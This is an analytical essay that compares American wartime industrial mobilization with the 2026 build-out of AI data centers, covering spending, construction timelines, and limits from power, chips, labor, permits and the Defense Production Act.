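Higgs argues that wartime prosperity was largely an illusion. In official figures, total consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, rose 4 to 5 percent between 1941 and 1944, but the population grew almost as fast, so spending per person barely changed. Higgs also thinks the official price indexes missed a good deal of inflation because sellers evaded price controls and lowered quality. Using Friedman and Schwartz's price index, he finds that consumption per person fell more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and did not regain its 1941 level until after the war.

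The historian Harold Vatter objected to Higgs's series on the grounds that the number of civilians fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944 as men joined the forces. The total population was about 133 million in 1941. Dividing consumption by civilians alone would raise the 1944 figure per person by 7 or 8 percent relative to 1941, enough to cancel the fall in the series. Higgs replied that civilians could hardly be said to prosper by forcing millions of men into military service. This is a fair moral point, but it doesn't show that people at home consumed less.

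Rockoff takes a more favorable view, noting that total consumption, adjusted for inflation, was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, and that Americans bought plenty of books, magazines and movie tickets. By Higgs's figures, consumption per person in 1943 and 1944 was about 2 percent below 1940. Civilians probably consumed about as much as in 1941, though with less choice and more work. They could not buy new cars or most appliances, and many spent hours looking for scarce goods. Disabling injuries per hour worked in factories rose more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943.

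Higgs estimates that output excluding military spending fell 14 percent between 1941 and 1943. He leaves out weapons because they neither satisfy consumers nor help produce consumer goods later. Kuznets took the opposite view during the war, arguing that national survival was as important a purpose as individual welfare. Higgs's figure is useful for measuring what remained for civilian use, but it is a poor guide to how much the country could produce.

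The largest cuts were in investment. Private investment fell 64 percent between 1941 and 1943 by Higgs's figures, although the drop is overstated because the national accounts count government-financed war plants as government spending. Builders started 619,500 private homes in 1941 and 138,700 in 1944. The stock of roads, bridges, waterworks and similar public facilities grew 4.2 percent a year from 1929 to 1941 but less than 0.2 percent a year from 1941 to 1948.

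## How fast AI data centers are being built

A few technology companies are paying for most of the data centers, chip plants and power supply being built for AI. Five of them plan up to $828 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, up to $88 billion.

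### Spending as a share of the economy

US GDP is roughly $33 trillion, so $828 billion is about 2.5 percent of it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper published in June, puts the biggest companies' spending at $670 billion, or about 2 percent. Companies have since raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that the four largest, without SpaceX, planned at least $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by October.

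These totals include things other than AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and SpaceX also builds rockets. Some of the data centers are outside the United States. By the narrower measure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

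American aircraft procurement peaked during the war at about 10 percent of prewar GDP, four times the share of GDP that the five companies now spend. Part of the difference arises because the economy was smaller in 1939 than in 1944. As a share of 1944 output, the same aircraft were roughly 5 percent by the Commerce Department's estimate or 7 percent by Kuznets's, still two to three times the companies' present share.

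In the third quarter, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. They can still borrow, and a shortage of money does not seem to be delaying them. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside firms were late delivering data center capacity.

### How satellite images date a data center

Companies seldom publish full construction records, so Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates construction and opening dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch dates the start of construction to the first image or permit that shows land clearing. It counts a building as operating when evidence shows that the building is drawing power, or when the building looks finished and has its cooling and electrical equipment. Without better evidence, Epoch assumes that a building opens 150 days after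 the roof is completed, or later if the equipment is missing.

Analysts also use the images to estimate a site's size, which the industry measures by the electric power it can use. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so they identify the chillers and fans around a building and calculate how much heat this equipment can remove. If they know how many chips the building holds, they can get a more reliable estimate by multiplying that number by the server power needed per chip.

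Both methods give IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. The whole site needs more than this because cooling and other equipment also use electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most other owners. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, has an estimated 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power, so the whole site has about 1,150 MW, or 1.15 gigawatts (GW). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average.

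About 80 percent of Epoch's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the whole Abilene site, that means a range of about 0.8 to 1.6 GW, so the month when it passed 1 GW is uncertain.

A building can also look finished before it works. In April 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, disclosed that only 200 MW was running there. Epoch AI then moved its estimated dates for the next two buildings from the beginning of April to late May, and for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

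### From cleared land to one gigawatt

The table gives Epoch AI's dates for seven large sites, with the months since land clearing in parentheses. The 1 GW dates are calculated from Epoch's IT power figures and multipliers. The last column shows when Epoch had expected each site to reach 1 GW, as published in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Whole site at 1 GW | Forecast of November 2025 |
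|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI), Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8) | June 2026 (16) | February 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16) | March 2026 (25) | January 2026 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16) | November 2026 (29) | July 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft), Georgia | April 2023 | October 2025 (30) | Finished in June 2026 below 1 GW | March 2026, borderline |
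| Prometheus (Meta), Ohio | April 2022 | October 2025 (42) | Expected in 2027 | May 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | April 2026 (33) | Expected in 2027 or 2028 | |
| Hyperion (Meta), Louisiana | December 2024 | Expected January 2028 (36) | Expected January 2028 (36) | |

Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene took 16 to 29 months to reach 1 GW. This fits the median of 2 to 2.5 years in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (July 2026). That median covers only sites that have reached 1 GW, so it excludes Prometheus, which was still below 1 GW in December 2026 after more than four and a half years of construction.

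Epoch AI's data center forecasts were too optimistic, even though it made them only two to eight months ahead. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. Fairwater Atlanta was smaller than expected, with 636 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

The first-operation dates are not fully comparable, because the sites opened with very different capacities. New Carlisle started with seven buildings and 398 MW of IT power, and Abilene with one building and 103 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that Abilene's first phase took 13 months, not Epoch's 16. They probably stop counting at the arrival of the first chips in June 2025, whereas Epoch counted until the building was full.

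Colossus 2 was faster partly because xAI started with an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company added batteries and chillers and installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. The first group of about 110,000 chips was running within eight months. Ford took 19 months from commitment to its first regular B-24, but the eight months for Colossus 2 are counted only from the start of land clearing.

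The time between a company's decision to build and the start of construction is mostly hidden. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, not counting the search for land and the early permits. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, finds that delivering a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land. Most of the intervals in the table would be longer if they were measured from commitment, as they are for the wartime plants.

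The industry as a whole has not peaked yet. In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of total site power. Colossus 2 had become the largest, with 1,246 MW of IT power.

### Announced projects that are late

Companies have started building the sites in the table, but many other announced projects have not got that far. In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's data center projects due that year could face delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. A typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity could not have opened in 2026. In the United States, companies had planned at least 16 GW across 140 projects but were building only about 5 GW, according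 to Sightline figures reported by TechSpot.

SemiAnalysis disputes the conclusion. It points out that new developers often announce enormous sites with unrealistic opening dates, sometimes before they have ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive. Such announcements are closer to Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft than to commitments, and they are a poor guide to how fast a serious builder can work.

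Some well-funded projects have been slow too. Oracle and OpenAI's ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, satellite images from early April showed six cleared plots, with real building work on only one. Satellite analysts at SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic for even the first building. They saw signs of possible delay at about 40 percent of AI data center sites. The companies denied being behind schedule.

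Spending by the largest companies suggests that their delays have been moderate. Microsoft's $5 billion cut was about 3 percent of its planned spending for the year, and the four largest companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. But companies can pay for chips and equipment well before they use them, so delays in opening the buildings may not show up in spending.

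### Power

In 2026, several sites were held back mainly by a lack of electric power. The clearest case is Prometheus, where Meta put chips in weatherproof tents to save construction time. Meta began clearing land for one group of tents in June 2025 and had finished their roofs by January 2026. At the end of August the tents looked complete, but they were still waiting for a gas power plant next door. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the plant will be fully running by the end of November. Another six tents, which also looked complete in August, may have to wait for a plant due in the third quarter of 2028.

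By contrast, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that new power stations will be ready to serve a 1.8 GW load at Hyperion from December 2026, more than a year before the first computers run there. Even during a national power shortage, then, the buildings at some sites can take longer than the power supply.

Companies build their own power plants because connecting to the grid takes so long. Connecting a large new source of electricity takes more than five years, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100 MW American data center is worth about $10 billion over its life, and opening a year late reduces that by about $550 million. This loss is much smaller than a year's revenue, which could exceed $2 billion, because most of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. Doubling the price of electricity would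 reduce the data center's value by only $441 million. The model rests largely on public data and many assumptions, but it explains why a company will pay for expensive temporary power.

The demand for on-site power has made gas turbines scarce. In 2025 the three largest makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines over five years. That is 20 GW a year worldwide, about as much as the 99 data center sites could use together. The makers were investing a combined $5 billion a year across all their businesses. They were hesitant to expand because they had done so heavily in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted some of them. American toolmakers hesitated to expand in 1940 for much the same reason.

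The *Dwarkesh Podcast* analysis argues that data center companies could overcome this caution by paying more. Power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost. If buyers paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for the 100 GW, the extra money would equal twenty years of the turbine makers' total investment. So buyers could afford to finance expansion, but new factories would still take time to build and equip. Turbines will remain scarce until about 2030 if output stays near the level planned in 2025 and demand doesn't fall.

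TechSpot also lists electrical equipment among the main constraints on data centers. Every large site needs transformers, which lower the high voltage of transmission lines, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. The large substation at Abilene was unfinished when the first building opened in September 2025, but a smaller one, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. The shortage of grid capacity therefore did not stop the first phase. Transformer makers face the same problem as turbine makers, because a new factory needs customers for decades to pay for itself. China is the largest producer of both transformers and switchgear, and American buyers could import more if trade policy allowed it.

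### Chips and memory

Servers and their chips make up most of a data center's cost. Epoch estimated in 2025 that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The most advanced chips come mainly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, while its customer Nvidia earned about $100 billion using only a fifth of TSMC's capacity. So the money for more chip plants exists, much as it did for the turbines. But the plants take years to build, and TSMC has to judge how long the demand will last.

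Large buyers are reserving supplies far in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These contracts give suppliers a better reason to expand than demand forecasts do, but leave less supply for buyers who did not sign early.

There is less evidence that a shortage of advanced chips has kept finished data centers empty. Companies usually install the chips last. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering them in June 2025, and the first building was full about three months later. The tents at Prometheus lacked power. Chip supply may still limit how many data centers companies decide to start, but satellite images would not show that.

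Memory chips, which hold the data that a processor is working on, are scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. Its forecast, reported by Android Authority on December 3, 2026, in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, implies that the shortage will last through 2027. Memory makers can switch existing production lines to AI products fairly quickly, which helps data centers but leaves less for other customers. They need new plants to increase total supply.

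### Electricians and other workers

More than 5,000 people were building the 1.2 GW site at Abilene in 2025, or about 4,200 per gigawatt. At that ratio, building 20 GW at once would take about 83,000 workers. The United States has 8 million construction workers and 800,000 electricians. Even if half of the 83,000 were electricians, they would be only about 5 percent of the country's electricians.

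A shortage is therefore more likely to be local. Abilene is a small city, so most of a crew of 5,000 has to come from elsewhere. Raveni and Psaroudis note in *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* that data centers compete for workers with other large infrastructure projects, which raises costs and disrupts schedules. High pay can move electricians between projects within weeks, but training a new electrician usually takes four or five years. If companies tried to build 100 GW in a few years, they would need about 417,000 workers at the same ratio, and moving workers between projects would no longer be enough.

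### Local opposition

Residents have more power to stop a data center than they had to stop a war plant. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026).

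The votes came too late to slow the sites that opened in 2026, and some restrictions apply only to new projects. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers when OpenAI and its partners already had a site there. Developers can also move to a more welcoming town. But they choose sites largely for access to power, and a limited number of towns have power to spare, so a refusal from one of those towns may delay construction more than the number of measures suggests. Since a large site takes two years or more to build, the main effect on capacity would come in 2028 or later.

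### Phones and computers

Phone and computer makers need many of the same memory chips as data centers, and AI companies are outbidding them. 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026) reports that the chip shortage was affecting even Apple by July. Apple warned that higher costs would reduce its sales and profit margins, and its shares fell 6.3 percent in a day.

Makers of cheap phones have less room to absorb the cost. These are IDC's forecasts from December:

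| | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average smartphone price, 2026 | up about 29% |
| Phone shipments, 2026 | down about 14%, with a further fall in 2027 |
| PC shipments, 2026 | down about 14%, with a further fall in 2027 |
| Phones priced under $200 | about 180 million in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025 |

The 29 percent overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone, because the average also rises when cheap models disappear. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of $150 and $650 phones, for an average of $400. If it halves the number of cheap phones and keeps prices the same, the average rises to $483, or 21 percent. The people who would have bought the missing $150 phones have to spend much more, buy a used phone or keep their old one.

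## Where the wartime comparison holds for AI and where it fails

The War Production Board (WPB) got steel for weapons in 1942 by banning the production of civilian cars, whereas AI companies in 2026 get memory chips by paying more than phone makers can. Some writers nevertheless expect the AI buildout to resemble a war mobilization, and a few of their predictions can already be checked against what has happened.

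### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The boldest version of the wartime comparison is *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted an "industrial mobilization" and opened with Niels Bohr's exaggerated remark that the Manhattan Project had turned the whole country into a factory. He assumed that the computing used to train the largest model would keep growing about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a single cluster of chips would cost more than $1 trillion by about 2030 and need 100 gigawatts (GW), over a fifth of American electricity production. As a precedent for such sums, he cited American borrowing during the Second World War, which he put at more than 60 percent of GDP, equivalent to over $17 trillion today.

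His physical forecasts for 2026 have held up well.

| | Forecast for about 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment worldwide | $500 billion | Almost $1 trillion, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Largest site | 1 GW | Two sites passed 1 GW by June |
| AI's power use, compared with US electricity production | 5% | About 4% for the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, if they run at full power |

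The investment total probably includes some ordinary data centers. Epoch AI's narrower measure for the United States alone was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, or about $460 billion a year.

He was probably too optimistic about revenue. He thought a company like Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion in annualized AI revenue by mid-2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

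His forecast of a 10 GW cluster by 2028 also looks too fast. The largest site in late November 2026 had about 1.2 GW of power for its computers, and successful builders were taking two years or more to reach their first gigawatt. He acknowledged that companies might spread a training run over many sites, which would make the power easier to find.

Aschenbrenner called supplying even 100 GW with natural gas "surprisingly doable." It would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could finish in ten months if each drilled three a month. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take roughly two years to build. He expected turbines to be harder to get than gas, but he underestimated the wait. Turbine supply was the binding limit, as machine tool supply was in 1941. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that GE Vernova has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028, and that large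 ones take two to three years or more to arrive.

### A national AI project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the government could do if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak. That share was 0.8 percent, which would now be about $244 billion a year. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent.

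They counted the arithmetic operations that three years of this spending could buy for a single training run:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The terms in parentheses add up the three years, with chips giving 30 percent better value each year. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the result.

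A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run when they wrote and two years ahead of the trend.

Five companies now plan up to $828 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than three times the sum Berg and Ho assumed for a national project. Such a project would therefore contribute mainly by pooling chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would make the largest training run four to five times bigger, which is about a year of normal growth.

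Power is the weakest part of the estimate. The second method implies chips equal to 27 million of Nvidia's H100s, which Berg and Ho say would need 7.4 GW. Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb, one kilowatt for each H100 equivalent, gives 27 GW. Berg and Ho get the lower figure by assuming that chips become 40 percent more efficient every year. They also factor in the 40 percent utilization rate, although a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power.

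Even 7.4 GW at one site would be about six times the largest site of late 2026. Berg and Ho suggest drawing on the 8.8 GW of gas plants due in 2027, with emergency powers to put the project's orders first. They compare this to the Manhattan Project's AAA priority ratings, but those worked because the bomb needed little of national output, while this project would take 84 percent of the new gas capacity. Much of that capacity was already meant for data centers, so other AI projects would lose the most.

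### Paying more to get power sooner

The 2025 analysis on Dwarkesh Patel's site relies on prices rather than government orders. Power generation is such a small part of a data center's cost that buyers can afford to pay double for it. According to the same analysis, chips lose nearly all their value in about three years, while the building lasts 12 to 20. A 1 GW data center holds roughly $30 billion of chips, which at that rate lose more than $800 million in value each month they wait for power. Most companies avoid part of this loss by taking delivery of the chips last.

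The wartime record supports the argument over several years. American toolmakers expanded once the Defense Plant Corporation paid them 30 percent up front. The support is weaker over a few months because, until new factories open, a higher bid only moves one buyer ahead of another.

Buyers can also use the existing grid better. The analysis cites a Duke University study that found the grid could carry another 76 GW if data centers cut their demand for 0.25 percent of the year, about 22 hours. The grid has this slack because most lines are full only at peak times.

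### Conversion and foreign suppliers

Detroit's car factories could switch to making tanks and aircraft engines, but no other kind of factory can switch to making advanced chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that a new chip plant of the largest kind costs about $20 billion. TSMC, which makes most of these chips, depends on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines.

The best reply is that chip makers can convert the plants they already have. AI took less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024 and phones took close to half, so TSMC can make many more AI chips by making fewer for phones, as memory makers are already doing. This works only until there is no other production left to switch to AI. On Aschenbrenner's projections, AI would need all of TSMC's 2024 capacity by about 2028 and four times as much by 2030. A program that large would have to wait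 for new plants, as the aluminum program did.

AI companies also have no War Production Board to ban rival uses of the resources they need. They can achieve much the same effect by outbidding other buyers, and phone makers are already selling fewer phones. But outbidding another AI company does not help the industry as a whole. High bids also do little against households, who can vote and who object to higher electricity bills.

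Many key inputs now come from abroad. Hot Air's *The Two-Front Illusion*, an essay on American defense production, argues that the 1940s economy had foundries, toolmakers and assembly plants close together, while a modern missile may use Japanese wafers and French infrared detectors. American officials cannot force deliveries from suppliers they don't know about. The United States also imports most of its large transformers, and the Center for American Progress' *Make It in America* (2026) urges the country to make more of its critical grid components at home.

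Foreign suppliers are a drawback mainly when they cannot or will not sell. In normal times they add capacity, and an American buyer can order a transformer from South Korea without waiting for a factory in Ohio. But a war over Taiwan could cut off chips as suddenly as Japan cut off rubber in 1942. Stockpiling would help only briefly, because chips go out of date about as fast as stored rubber spoils.

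### Permits and the grid

Aschenbrenner wrote that the barriers to building in the United States were "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments, environmental review and the regulation of utilities and transmission lines.

Figures in Phillips-Robins and colleagues support about half of this. In 2024, new power projects of more than 20 megawatts (MW) had waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid. They then needed another 35 months to begin operating, compared with 11 months for projects finished in 2007. Officials could shorten the first wait by changing the rules, but faster approval would do less for the second, which includes construction and waiting for equipment. Large transformers now take more than two years on average to arrive, up from about one year before the pandemic.

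Comparisons between countries also help separate the effects of rules from those of physical limits. The time from project approval to running chips is an estimated 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, according to the same source. The Emirates can order state-owned utilities to serve data centers first, yet this seems to save only about two months compared with favorable American states such as Texas. Germany's congested grid and slower procedures add a year and a half compared with the United States. Obstruction can evidently add far more time than government orders can save relative to Texas. However, the estimates are rough and leave out the search for land and early permits, where local opposition does much of its damage.

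### Revenue and better algorithms

The wartime government bought the weapons and usually owned the plants, so manufacturers did not need peacetime buyers for their bombers. AI companies do need customers, because data centers have to earn back the money invested in them over their lives. The Dwarkesh Podcast analysis put American AI investment at $400 billion a year in 2025. That year OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $20 billion between them, and their partners were spending roughly five times that amount on computing for the two companies.

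The revenue was considered plausible. If 27 million software engineers each used AI agents costing $1,000 a month, sales would reach $324 billion a year. Cash from advertising and cloud services also lets the largest companies wait for a return. Still, Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent. If the effect is similar in the other direction, a 5 percent shortfall lowers that value more than opening a year late does. Money could again become the binding limit on AI, though it almost never was for war production after 1940.

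Unlike wartime shipbuilders, AI developers can also substitute better algorithms for some of their hardware. The yards cut the labor in a Liberty ship by more than half, but the last ship needed about as much steel as the first. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that such progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, less than a two-thousandth of the run Berg and Ho imagined.

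An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, three and a half years of research would have the same effect as a 500-fold increase in computing power. A shortage of turbines or chips therefore holds AI back less than a shortage of steel held back tank production.

Algorithms can't replace hardware completely. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and companies need them to serve customers. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Gains in efficiency and hardware multiply each other, which is one reason companies keep investing in both.

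### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the main American law for directing industry today. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 law's three remaining parts.

| Part | What the president can do | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Make firms accept government orders and fill them first; allocate materials | Vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic |
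| Title III | Lend, guarantee loans, subsidize production and promise to buy | Munitions, minerals and energy |
| Title VII | Make voluntary agreements with industry and collect information | Reports from AI companies on how they trained their models |

The Defense Production Act is weaker than the wartime laws. Congress let its powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Berg and Ho therefore appear to be wrong that the government could use the act to requisition power plants near a data center. The government could still use priority orders to make suppliers fill certain orders for turbines and transformers first.

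The allocation power is closest to what the WPB had, and presidents have hardly used it since the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) also notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that firms can normally refuse a priority order for something they do not supply. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case for taking a factory's existing chips than for ordering it to make new ones.

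So far, officials have applied the act to AI models and not to building data centers. President Biden used Title VII in a since-rescinded order requiring developers to report on training and safety tests. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to give the military unrestricted access to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a better case for changing the terms on an existing model than for making Anthropic retrain it.

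The government has used the Defense Production Act more directly for electric power. On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations on energy, including the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which covers grid equipment. The determinations waived the act's conditions on Title III spending, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026). One of those conditions normally requires Congress to pass a law authorizing any project above $50 million.

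Congress set aside only $1 billion in July 2025, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the main awards.

| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

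Coal accounts for $500 million of the $592 million. The transmission project should add 290 MW, about a quarter of what the Abilene site needs. New York officials have opposed the pipeline for years, and a federal subsidy does not by itself give the builder a state permit.

Ordinary grants may do more. In September the Energy Department announced nearly $2 billion for 31 grid projects. PBS News' *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (2026) says the projects should add more than 23 GW. That would exceed the full demand of the 99 AI sites Epoch AI tracks, although the new power will also serve homes and other businesses.

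Emergency powers can also work against data centers. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government authorized a power distributor to move large customers onto backup supplies if needed to prevent blackouts. In 1944, by contrast, the WPB put the Hanford plant ahead of other customers.

Congress has been extending the act itself for short periods. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then renewed it until September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of the temporary funding law for autumn 2026. A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might change little for power plants, because Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025.

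### Artillery shells since 2022

The expansion of 155-millimeter artillery shell production is a recent test of what government money can do without wartime controls. American plants were making about 14,000 of these shells a month when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

| Date | Shells a month |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | About 14,000 |
| December 2022 | Army aims for 40,000 by 2025 |
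| 2023 | Army raises its target to 100,000 by about October 2025 |
| October 2023 | About 28,000 |
| Late 2024 | About 40,000 |
| Mid-2025 | Still about 40,000; Army moves the 100,000 target to mid-2026 |

The Army met its first target on time and missed the second by a wide margin. Output nearly tripled in under three years. By comparison, American factories built eight times as many military aircraft in 1942 as in 1940.

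The delays resembled those Nuffield's managers faced at Castle Bromwich. A new plant for shell bodies in Mesquite, Texas, opened in May 2024, but its production lines were late. The United States had also stopped making TNT, the explosive in many of the shells, in the 1980s, and the Army did not sign a contract for a new plant, in Kentucky, until November 2024.

The temporary funding law of September 2026 bars the Defense Department from starting new production or raising output above fiscal 2026 rates until December 11, unless the law makes an exception, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* describes the same limits. During World War II, by contrast, the Defense Plant Corporation could start building before Congress had voted all the money. The 2026 limits came after the need for weapons had grown.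 The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports that the president turned to the Defense Production Act in June, after the war with Iran ran down American stocks.

The shell program is only a partial guide to AI. It cost billions of dollars, while AI companies are spending hundreds of billions and can change their plans without a vote in Congress. But both have to buy specialized equipment in an economy still producing civilian goods. The shell program suggests that a government can double output fairly quickly at existing plants, and that the next doubling takes much longer if it requires new plants.

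### Efforts to slow AI down

The wartime agencies argued about what to build first, but they all wanted more production. In 2026, some of the people in charge of AI wanted to slow the most advanced work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

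Three major proposals in Congress would let the government stop dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None had become law by early December. These measures target the training and release of models, so companies could keep building data centers while they waited for permission to use them for the most advanced training. A long delay would still lower the return on the data centers and might eventually reduce construction.

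### Which programs people remember

People who want a crash program for AI tend to cite the Manhattan Project, Willow Run and the Liberty ships. All three succeeded, in a country that enemy bombers never reached. Few people cite the large new shipyard for the boatbuilder Higgins, which the government canceled, or the "quick butadiene" plan, which saved little time. A forecast based on the famous cases will overestimate how fast capacity can be built.

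Retellings also make the successes look faster than they were. *The Two-Front Illusion*, which doubts that the United States could repeat its wartime performance, says Willow Run went from groundbreaking to a bomber an hour in just over two years. That took almost three years, not counting the two months before Ford broke ground.

Bombing would have slowed the American programs too, as it did Britain's aircraft factories. Data centers are large, fixed targets, and an Iranian drone has already hit one belonging to Amazon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive. For a long conflict, they assume a one-year delay, 20 percent higher construction costs excluding computers, and expensive insurance. Under those assumptions, a data center in the Emirates is worth about 7.8 percent less than one in the United States.

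The wartime programs also began in economies with slack, which made them faster than a similar program would be in a busy economy. But some of the evidence is biased toward delay. The shell program became well known partly because it missed its target, and newspapers report late data centers more often than those finished on time. The British aircraft program is a useful check on the American cases because it included obsolete bombers, air raids and missed targets. It took about eight years to go from the first shadow factories to peak output.
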